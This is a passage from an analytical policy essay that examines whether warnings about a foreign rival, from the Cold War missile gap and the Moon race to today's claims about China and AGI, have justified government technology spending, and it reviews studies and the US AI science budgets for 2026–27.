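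China became the rival in 2010, when one of its computers topped the list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Two months later, President Barack Obama mentioned it in his State of the Union address and spoke of a "Sputnik moment". In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, a much cheaper response than a new programme. The next Chinese machine to lead the list, in 2016, used processors designed in China, although Chinese engineers had been working on such chips before the ban.

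The larger response was to build exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. In 2016 the Department of Energy began a project to prepare hardware and software for them, which cost about $1.8 billion over seven years. The machines themselves cost roughly $500 million to $600 million each. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the department's Office of Science by about 17% while increasing funding for its computing programme. Congress rejected the overall cut and gave computing more than the administration had requested. The computing programme's budget grew from under $200 million a year in the early 2000s to more than $1 billion in fiscal 2021.

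Competition with China was probably one reason computing did so well in 2017, since officials had warned that the United States was about to lose its lead. But the weapons laboratories, civilian scientists and the laboratories' home states also wanted the new supercomputers. The first, Frontier, reached exascale speed at Oak Ridge in 2022. By then specialists had reported that China already had two such computers and had not entered them in the rankings. If so, the United States had lost the race to exascale without much public notice, and it kept building. El Capitan, which became the world's fastest listed computer in 2024, went to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California.

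## How accurate have claims about the rival been?

Governments usually have to decide what to spend before they can see what a rival has built, so the competitive-threat argument nearly always depends on an estimate of the rival's progress. China, for example, did not enter its exascale computers in the public rankings, so American officials had to estimate how far it had got. Supporters of the American supersonic airliner overrated Concorde, and many Western officials overrated Japan's Fifth Generation computers, even though both rivals had published their plans. The Soviet Union hid most of its military work, and American estimates of it were sometimes wrong by a factor of a hundred.

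### Bombers and missiles

At a Moscow air display in 1955, Soviet pilots flew ten Bison heavy bombers past the crowd, then apparently flew the same aircraft past again in a different formation. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft are always under repair, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union might have 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the episode that reprints one of the secret estimates.

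In that estimate, from March 1956, the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another heavy bomber, by mid-1959. They had very little evidence about production. They reasoned that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack the United States, could not yet rely on missiles, and would therefore build many bombers. They warned that they could not be confident in the numbers, but the warning had little effect on the public outcry over a "bomber gap".

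By 1958 CIA analysts had corrected the forecast by studying Soviet aircraft factories, partly with photographs from the U-2 spy plane. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 used as tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The original projections had come from the US Air Force, which needed money for its own bombers.

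Fear of a "missile gap" replaced fear of the bomber gap almost at once. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, in August 1957, and launched Sputnik that October. Before Sputnik, American analysts expected Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Afterwards they changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

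The table sets Garthoff's figures for what the Soviet Union had beside some of the forecasts.

| Weapon | Forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 by mid-1959 (made in 1956) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Tankers to refuel medium bombers | 850 by 1959 (made in 1954) | About 70 |
| ICBMs | Up to 500 by mid-1961 (made in 1957) | 4 |
| ICBMs, Air Force forecast | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 (made in 1961) | Reached that number in 1971 |

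Part of the missile error arose because politicians compared the number of missiles analysts estimated the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now gave the probable Soviet force instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

Official estimates were slow to reflect better evidence. Early in 1960 the agencies formed a small group of analysts to look for deployed missiles, and in April the group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only working ICBM site. The estimate at the time was 35 missiles by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961, according to a declassified Department of Defense history. In August the agencies still thought there might be 700 by mid-1963.

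US intelligence analysts stopped believing in a missile gap after satellites photographed much of the Soviet Union. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), from that September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50, arguing partly that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" implied a substantial force. Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing. He had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and he told his son that the number didn't matter much as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

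Besides helping Khrushchev, the false estimates strengthened the Air Force's case for its own missiles and gave John F. Kennedy an issue in the 1960 election, when he said that the Soviets would be ahead in these weapons in the early 1960s. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the popular story that Kennedy did not know better until he became president. Officials had briefed him, and he preferred the Air Force's figures to theirs. But we can't tell whether he or the Air Force believed those figures. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) defends the analysts, arguing that they contributed to the scare but did not cause it. It attributes the scare mainly to the run of Soviet successes that began in summer 1957, which impressed analysts, legislators and the public.

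### The nuclear-powered bomber

The United States had been trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which could have stayed in the air for days, since 1946. The reactor needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and by 1958 senior officials wanted to cancel the programme. On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week (1958) reported that the Soviet Union was already test-flying such an aircraft. Its editorial called the news "a sickening shock" to Americans who had worked on their own version despite "financial starvation". Denis Chavez, chairman of the Senate's military appropriations subcommittee, promptly offered President Eisenhower all the money he wanted for a nuclear aircraft, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber*.

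The magazine's story about a nuclear-powered aircraft was false. The aircraft it described had conventional engines and did not fly until October 1959. Eisenhower told reporters that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the claim. Garthoff (2016), a former CIA analyst who compared the article with secret estimates from the time, thinks somebody invented most of it to win support for the American programme. The magazine's editor later argued that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", because the United States was falling behind anyway.

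Aviation Week's retrospective *1958* calls the magazine's own report a hoax that helped to extend funding for a few more years. That probably overstates the article's effect. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the congressional committee on atomic energy had blocked a decision to cancel in 1958, when alarm over Sputnik was helping any programme with a Soviet rival. Eisenhower agreed to sharp cuts in June 1959, only six months after the article. Kennedy ended the programme on 28 March 1961 because ICBMs had made it unnecessary. He put the cost at about $1 billion over 15 years, while Garthoff's figure of about $7 billion probably allows for later inflation. Nobody had flown an aircraft on nuclear power or built a prototype, as the GAO, Congress's auditors, reported in *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963).

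The Soviet Union did have a nuclear aircraft programme. In December 1955 the US Air Force flew a bomber carrying a working reactor to test the shielding. The reactor did not power the aircraft, but Soviet intelligence took the flight as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber, so Soviet scientists stepped up their work. They flew a similar test in summer 1961, found the shielding problem too great, and stopped.

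American analysts knew almost none of this. In 1957 they wrote that they had no positive evidence of a Soviet programme but thought, correctly, that one was probably under way. Garthoff found that their later estimates followed the fortunes of the American programme more closely than the little they knew about the Soviet one. While the American programme was alive, some officials were reluctant to weaken the argument that competition justified it. The Soviet danger therefore seemed to fade as the American programme lost support, so the estimates are poor evidence that the danger justified the spending.

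### The Moon race that one side denied

Some warnings were right. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had more powerful rockets than the United States. But the assumption that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of them ready to fire was wrong, because the rocket was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers.

The claim that the Soviet Union was trying to land people on the Moon was wrong when Apollo began but became right three years later. In April 1961 American analysts thought the Soviet Union might manage a landing by about 1969. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*, they had no evidence of a landing programme because none existed. In July 1963 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences correctly told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that the Soviet Union had rejected a landing for the time being. That year Senator William Fulbright said that the United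 States was probably racing only itself.

Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, came to a similar conclusion in summer 1963, but his superiors did not publish his report and turned down a second version in 1964. Stevens suspected that Albert Wheelon, who ran the agency's science directorate, was protecting Apollo, whose administrator had been telling people that the Soviets were racing. Wheelon did not remember intervening, and said he would have wanted to be sure before sending out an estimate that would affect national policy. Stevens accepted that his evidence had been thin.

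Wheelon was right to be cautious. On 3 August 1964 the Soviet leadership issued a secret decree to land cosmonauts on the Moon in 1967 or 1968. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, published the details from a draft he had found in a Russian archive. Soviet leaders had not taken Kennedy's promise seriously at first, and Siddiqi thinks Apollo's progress clearly influenced their change of plan. The United States had started the race alone and then helped to draw the Soviet Union into it. Fulbright's claim was therefore correct in 1963 but no longer true a year later.

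The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon, and all four launches of its giant N-1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. It then denied that it had ever tried to land people there, and many Americans believed it. *The Soviet Response to the Moon Landing* (Little, 2019) reports that the television presenter Walter Cronkite told viewers in 1974 that the Russians had never been in the race. *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program* (Lindroos) records that the Soviet government acknowledged the programme in a newspaper article on 18 August 1989. That December, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that they had seen a Soviet lunar lander in a Moscow teaching laboratory.

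The CIA had not believed the denials. Its analysts had watched the launch site grow in satellite photographs from 1963 and judged the Soviet schedule quite accurately. But they could not tell from the photographs how badly the work was going. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990) recounts that in 1968 the Soviets were hauling mock-up rockets to the launch pad to test its equipment, and that the mock-ups looked impressive from orbit. These sightings helped persuade NASA to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, earlier than planned.

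### Exaggeration and its limits

In most of these cases the rival's project was real, but claims exaggerated its size, speed or usefulness. The Soviet Union built heavy bombers and ICBMs and worked on a nuclear aircraft, and Concorde and the Fifth Generation computers were also real projects. Advocates can therefore usually point to something true, and someone applying the break-even rule can mistake a real but weak project for a high chance that the rival will succeed.

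In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that such mistakes should make governments wary of new races. Besides the missile gap, they discuss the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Hitler, however, had decided against an all-out effort to build one in June 1942. The American project took about 0.4% of national output in 1944 and helped the Soviet Union, whose spies stole its secrets. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. They want governments to gather more intelligence and assess it soberly, and they warn against complacency about China and Russia.

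Underestimating a rival can do more harm than overestimating one, and American analysts worked on this principle. They thought that too low an estimate might end in defeat, while too high an estimate would only mean spending too much on defence. They still underestimated the size of the Soviet army in the early 1950s and of the Soviet medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957. Garthoff thinks that neither mistake had an important influence on policy. This is only weak evidence against the analysts' principle, because the two sides never fought the war in which such mistakes would have mattered.

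Garthoff objects more convincingly that the insurance was not harmless. American analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that Soviet leaders might be reacting to American ones. Both the nuclear aircraft and the Moon programme show that they sometimes were. Exaggerating a rival's plans can therefore lead the rival to adopt them.

We also can't tell from these cases how often warnings are false. Historians write about the missile gap because it was a spectacular error, while the many routine estimates that turned out to be roughly right get little attention. A handful of famous scares therefore doesn't show that the next warning is probably wrong, but it is a good reason to ask where the numbers came from.

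### China and AGI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be the first to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The commission made this its top recommendation and stressed partnerships between government and companies, but gave no specific investment plan. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners and reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

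The commission offered little evidence of such a race. It described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying from one to another, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but that claim is about technology in general, not AGI in particular. The journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found basic mistakes, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a definition that required AGI both to equal people and to surpass the best of them. He compared the episode to the missile gap.

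Lovely's point about the missing evidence is strong, because the commission had every reason to publish good evidence if it had any. His point about the mistakes is weaker, because a commission can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right about China. He claimed only that nobody had shown that China was racing, not that it wasn't. Helberg had an interest in the claim as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, but that doesn't make the claim false.

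Lovely relied on China's 2017 national AI plan, in which the State Council, the country's cabinet, said China should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry and promised new laws and ethical rules. These are the aims of an ordinary, if ambitious, industrial policy. But a plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations.

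The later evidence is mixed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, says openly that AGI is its goal. But the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, public services and consumer products, with a target of 70% adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest would probably care less about adoption, although it could pursue both.

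The Chinese state's spending on AI is hard to measure. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion. That money is meant to be invested over several years, and local governments, state banks and other state-backed funds also pay for data centres and companies. The total depends on which of these are counted, so an American advocate can honestly quote a large figure or a small one.

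China's technical position is clearer. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models, so outsiders can test them. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, and the leading laboratories have some that are stronger than their public ones.

There is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies are close behind American ones and that some of them want to build AGI, which is enough to support some kind of competitive-threat argument. There is much less evidence for the threat that a new Manhattan Project would be meant to counter, a crash programme by the Chinese state to build AGI first. Chinese companies' habit of giving models away also fits badly with such a programme, although the state could be running one in secret. The Soviet decision of 1964 suggests that China's position could change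 quickly, especially if the United States announced a crash programme of its own.

### What would make an estimate checkable

A rival's public statements can mislead in either direction. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile strength and hid his Moon programme. The people at home who know most about a technology also tend to benefit when a rival looks threatening. The Arms Control Association points out that governments often ask companies to assess foreign weapons when the same companies could win contracts to counter them. The Army and Navy estimated Soviet missile numbers more accurately than the Air Force, but they competed with it for money, so they had their own reasons to prefer low estimates.

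Strength in AI is harder to measure than a missile force, which analysts could eventually count in photographs. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that there is no agreed measure of strength in AI and that selective statistics can support any story. By his figures, American companies have twice as many AI researchers as Chinese companies and invest almost three times as much, but some studies put China ahead in investment in AI start-ups. Belfield and Ruhl, citing the AI researcher Missy Cummings, add that advances in software are fairly easy to fake.

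Outsiders can still check some claims about a rival's progress in AI. Satellite photographs show large data centres and the power stations that feed them, as they once showed the Soviet launch site. Governments can track many purchases of advanced chips, although Lewis notes that a country can make up for weaker chips by using more of them or writing better software. Outsiders can also test any model that a company releases. They cannot see unreleased models, new training methods or a leader's intentions, so claims that rest mainly on those deserve less confidence.

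Officials can therefore make a warning checkable by stating it as a forecast with a date and a probability. No observation would contradict the claim that "China is racing towards AGI". But analysts could score a forecast that there is a 40% chance of a Chinese model matching the best public American one by the end of 2027, or a forecast that the Chinese state will concentrate most of the country's advanced chips in a single project by then. Congress could ask for such forecasts from analysts whose budgets do not depend on the answer, and have them publish their dissents, which the agencies recorded in secret in 1961. It could also decide in advance which results would lead it to spend more and which to stop.

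## What do studies of many programmes and countries find?

The missile gap, Apollo, Concorde and the Super Collider are all famous cases, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose 100 programmes have a foreign rival and 100 don't, and half of each group survives a funding crisis, so the rival makes no difference. Historians then write about all 50 survivors that had a rival, because a race makes a good story, but about only ten of the cancelled programmes with a rival, ten survivors without one and ten cancelled programmes without one. Among the programmes they cover, 83% of those with a rival survived (50 of 60), against 50% of those without (10 of 20). If historians preferred spectacular cancellations, the bias would run the other way. Programmes that governments refused to start would hardly appear at all.

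Studies that compare many programmes or countries can reduce this bias if researchers choose the cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how the cases turned out.

### The technology pork barrel

In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) compared six American programmes meant to produce commercially useful technology: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They explained the programmes' histories mainly by the incentives of elected politicians. Contracts for a new technology bring jobs to particular districts before the next election, while its benefits come years later and are spread across the country. Politicians therefore tend to use technology programmes, like other spending, to reward constituents, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the argument.

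Governments often start building too early because a demonstration plant brings far more contracts than laboratory research. A programme gains defenders as its contracts reach more districts, so it has more defenders than ever by the time the results disappoint.

Cohen and colleagues judged only the satellite programme a clear success, and NASA ended it in the 1970s. They thought the solar cell programme had made good progress, but the government cut it heavily. Both programmes were small and had few contractors to defend them. Synthetic fuels, which cost about $3 billion, "had a quality of madness", according to a passage quoted in the magazine Regulation. The foreign threat in that case was dependence on imported oil, and no rival was racing to build the same plants.

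The claim that governments rarely stop such programmes needs some qualification. Of the four programmes Cohen and colleagues considered failures, only the shuttle lasted. Congress ended the airliner in 1971, the breeder reactor in 1983 and the synthetic fuels programme a few years later. The cases better support a weaker claim, that Congress stops failing programmes late.

### The Clinch River breeder reactor

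An ordinary nuclear reactor gets most of its energy from a form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. A breeder reactor turns the common form into plutonium, which reactors can also burn, and it can produce more fuel than it uses. In the early 1970s American officials expected uranium to become scarce, so the government planned a demonstration breeder on the Clinch River in Tennessee at a cost of about $400 million, of which electricity companies promised $257 million.

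President Jimmy Carter tried to stop the project in 1977 because plutonium can also be made into bombs and he feared that other countries would follow the American example. But Congress kept funding the reactor, and Ronald Reagan supported it after taking office in 1981. Supporters argued, correctly, that France and the Soviet Union were ahead. France had been generating electricity with its Phénix breeder since 1973 and was building a much larger one, and the Soviet Union had two in operation by 1980.

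By then the estimated cost had passed $3 billion, and Congress's auditors later put it at about $8 billion. Uranium had also become cheap again because electricity companies had cancelled many of the nuclear plants that would have needed it. Groups such as the National Taxpayers Union, which objected to the subsidy, joined environmentalists and opponents of nuclear proliferation in opposing the project, much as critics of the airliner's cost had joined critics of its noise. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate majority leader, defended the project, but on 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to stop funding it.

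Congress ended the reactor in 1983, even though its rivals were real and ahead of the United States and the Cold War was unusually tense. In the break-even rule, p was 100%, but L had become very small, because a country with plenty of cheap uranium lost little by not having a breeder and could have bought the technology later. France closed its large breeder in the late 1990s after years of faults.

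The reactor's survival from 1977 to 1983 is harder to explain. Its supporters cited foreign rivals throughout those years, but contractors, a powerful senator and, from 1981, the president also backed it. Six programmes are too few to separate these influences. If having a rival raised a programme's chance of surviving each annual vote from 90% to 93%, its chance of surviving eight votes would rise from 43% to 56%. A researcher would need about 230 programmes with a rival and 230 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. No country has started nearly that many frontier technology programmes, so comparing them could miss a real but modest effect of rivalry.

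### Creative insecurity

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that new technology threatens established industries and workers, who press governments to block it. In his account, a government overrides them when it fears foreign enemies more than conflict at home, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". It then needs innovation to build its own weapons or to earn foreign currency for essential imports.

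Taylor (2018), in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others*, measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. He scored countries from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where foreign threats do. Countries with more external threats tended to innovate more between 1970 and 2010. He classes Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as rapid innovators, and all are small or medium-sized states with larger or hostile neighbours. Between 1975 and 1995, countries that faced more serious military threats also tended to have higher innovation rates.

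These are correlations, and the threat score makes them hard to interpret. A country scores higher if it has few strikes, low inequality and no recent civil war, all of which could help innovation even in a country with no enemies. Canada is among the most innovative countries on Taylor's list and has no hostile neighbour. Patents are also a poor measure of state programmes, since much military work is secret and governments don't patent achievements such as a Moon landing.

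Taylor's account of how countries catch up also has little to do with large state projects. He stresses ways of getting knowledge from abroad, such as sending students to foreign universities, hiring foreign consultants and attracting foreign companies' factories and laboratories. A threatened government could do all of this without trying to be first in any technology.

*Innovation and Threats* (2020) measured threats more directly, by the power of states whose foreign policy differed enough from the country's own to count as unfriendly. Countries facing greater threats innovated more and tended to be at the frontier of defence technology. But the measure doesn't capture how frightened people were, so it would have missed the effect of the missile gap, which raised American fears without any change in Soviet strength.

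### Technology adoption since 1820

The largest study covers how technology spreads, not how it is invented. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across more than 150 countries from 1820 to 2008. They argue that governments resist domestic lobbies more when power is spread among many states, because each state is then more likely to face a challenge.

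They measured how concentrated power was with an index used widely in international relations:

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and π is the average of a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. With four states, two of which held half the power each, it would be 0.58. The actual index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

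On average, the number of units of a technology per person grew by 4.26% a year. Milner and Solstad estimate that a fall in concentration from 0.28 to 0.24, which is one standard deviation, raises that to 5.6%. Over ten years, a country's railway track or telephones per person would grow by more than 70%, instead of a little over 50%. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

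The study has more than 80,000 observations, but concentration is the same for every country in a given year. The evidence on its effect therefore comes from only 188 years, and neighbouring years are very alike. When Milner and Solstad analysed those 188 years directly, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Adding the spread of democracy cut the estimated effect of concentration by about a third. The result held in many other checks, such as leaving out iron, steel and energy, which partly measure technology themselves.

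Their index also rates the Cold War as a period of fairly weak competition, because the two superpowers held so much of the world's power, even though the United States went to the Moon in those years to beat the Soviet Union. The index measures the pressure on an average country, which can be low while two countries compete fiercely. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for these 20 technologies, and invention is closer to what a frontier programme attempts.

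Their historical example shows how the pressure might work. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state-funded railways, and private attempts to build them had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People had known about the military uses of railways for years, so it was the sense of danger that was new. By the early 1870s, long after the war had ended, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on railways.

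Milner and Solstad chose Sweden to illustrate their theory, so the case can't also be a test of it. The long run of spending also has an obvious explanation besides fear, which is that the railways worked and cut freight rates by more than half.

### Federal research and NASA's budget

*Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll, 1995) reports that national security was the dominant theme of US federal research policy from the Second World War until the late 1980s, and that defence took more than half of the money. According to Noll, new threats have generally raised federal research budgets, while large wars such as Vietnam have lowered them.

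The years after Sputnik are the standard example. Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, reports that research and development rose from 3.5% to 11.7% of federal spending in about a decade, but his figures show that the growth began earlier. After inflation, defence research grew about 12% a year both from 1949 to 1957 (2.4-fold) and from 1957 to 1967 (3.2-fold). Civilian research grew about 13% a year before Sputnik. Afterwards it grew about 28% a year with space included and 16% without it. The extra growth was therefore mostly in space, where the Soviet Union had visibly won. Rivalry may also have kept growth in the other budgets from slowing, but these figures can't show that.

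*The Endless Space Race*, an undergraduate thesis by Melamed (2020), sorted about 40 years of NASA's spending into programmes that served competition with other countries and programmes that served cooperation. Competitive spending, which was most of the total, rose in years with more military conflicts, while cooperative spending was linked to economic conditions.

Forty annual figures are very few for a regression that tests several explanations. The results also depend on how Melamed sorted the programmes, and some, such as a space station, can serve both purposes. Conflicts are a poor measure of a rival's activity in space. For example, NASA's budget fell every year from 1966 to 1971, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Counting Soviet launches would test the rivalry more directly. Melamed says the relationship needs to be confirmed by further statistical work.

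### Does naming China raise support for spending?

Rivalry might also keep programmes alive by making voters more willing to pay for them. Few experiments have tested this for technology. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the closest one, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by a research centre then based at Oxford. All of them read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. In the first, a National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

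The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The official's message made little difference. Musk's warning reduced agreement by 27%, but Hawking's, which mentioned the same danger, had little effect. It is therefore hard to say what changed people's answers, and the Musk result could be partly due to chance.

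The experiment is also a weak test of the effect of naming China, because everyone had read about China before the articles appeared. It shows that one more argument for staying ahead added little.

An experiment on school spending had a similar result. *The Consequences of International Comparisons for Public Support of K–12 Education* describes a national survey in which some Americans first answered two questions about international competitiveness. They rated their local schools lower than the other respondents did, but were no more willing to spend more on them. People can apparently accept that their country is falling behind without wanting to pay to catch up.

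In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States*, messages about the threat from China raised support for an assertive foreign policy by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. The threat can also reduce support for research with Chinese partners. SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* reports an experiment with 7,154 American scientists, in which 48% unconditionally supported a proposal for public funding with a German partner, but only 30% did so when the same proposal had a Chinese partner.

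Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 people and found that telling some of them about AI's environmental benefits made them more willing to subsidise its adoption. So the weak effect of the 2018 message about China probably doesn't mean that opinions on AI spending are fixed. But the two surveys were seven years apart and asked about different kinds of spending, so their results aren't directly comparable.

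All these experiments measured opinions within a single survey, while a programme has to survive years of votes. Their respondents were members of the public or scientists, not the members of Congress who vote on funding, and Apollo kept its funding without majority public support.

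## How much public money does the race with China secure for AI?

American politicians of both parties now cite China when they argue about science funding, so the budgets since 2025 show whether the threat argument wins votes. By early December 2026 the White House had announced a national plan, a presidential "mission" and a pledge of $5 billion for AI in science, but Congress had added very little money for any of them.

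### What the White House promised

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. At a House hearing on the plan, the Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte of California, said that the Chinese Communist Party was trying to undermine American leadership in AI (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). The plan sets out tasks for agencies in innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy but has no funding of its own. The administration had already asked Congress in May 2025 to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%.

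The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme, followed on 24 November 2025. It aims to speed up research by connecting the government's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories to AI models. Officials have compared it with the Manhattan Project, as the congressional commission did with its 2024 proposal for AGI, but Genesis is meant to apply AI to science, not to win a race to AGI. It had no defined budget at its launch, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

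Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, defends it by pointing to the threat from foreign rivals. In April 2026 he told an audience in Washington that the government lacked enough supercomputers for AI, and asked how fast "our strategic competitors and adversaries", "namely China", were moving. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that he also warned of a "strategic surprise" from which the country might not recover.

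The Department of Energy started with money it already had. It announced $320 million of investments in December 2025, and in March 2026 it invited teams to compete for $293 million to apply AI to more than 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. The smaller grants were $500,000 to $750,000, and the larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. In July the department chose nearly 300 projects. It stressed in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) that applications had come from all 50 states, which is useful when a programme needs votes in Congress. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports a further $159 million for larger projects in October, and $96 million for early-career researchers.

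The largest figure came on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Kovac reports that this money comes from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios told the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. So the pledge mostly redirects existing research money, and some of it may pay for AI research that the agencies would have done anyway.

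Companies have promised Genesis another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to their models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The value of such gifts depends on the price the donor puts on them, as with the Russian discounts on equipment for the Super Collider.

### What Congress appropriated

The table gives the main requests and decisions in billions of dollars. The House figures for 2027 are only proposals from its appropriations committee.

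| | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested | 2027 House proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 7.1 | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 |
| New Office of AI and Quantum | none | none | 1.2 | none |

The 2027 figures for the foundation come from the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and most of the Energy Department figures come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Some appropriators use a broader count that puts the Office of Science's 2026 budget at $8.4 billion, which makes the proposed 2027 increase about half as large.

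Trump signed the 2026 act on 23 January, after Congress had rejected most of his proposed cuts. Competition with China may partly explain the rejection. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the research money was necessary "to maintain U.S. competitiveness". Her Democratic counterpart, Patty Murray, accused Trump of trying to "let our competitors do laps around us" and of killing thousands of good jobs (Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026)).

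But Congress protected research with no connection to AI just as firmly. It kept 55 NASA missions that Trump wanted to end, along with weather and climate research. Riddle (2026) reports in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding* that NASA's supporters had sent Congress more than 100,000 messages. If fear of China had been the main reason Congress protected AI research, AI should have done much better than weather forecasting.

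Computing did somewhat better than other sciences at the Energy Department. Its advanced computing programme received $1.12 billion in 2026, about 8% more than the year before, while the Office of Science as a whole grew by 2% at most. The House committee proposed another 5% for computing in 2027. Competition with China may explain some of the extra money, but the whole increase for 2026 was $80 million. Congress also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for its AI testing centre. It told the agency to evaluate Chinese as well as American AI (MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*).

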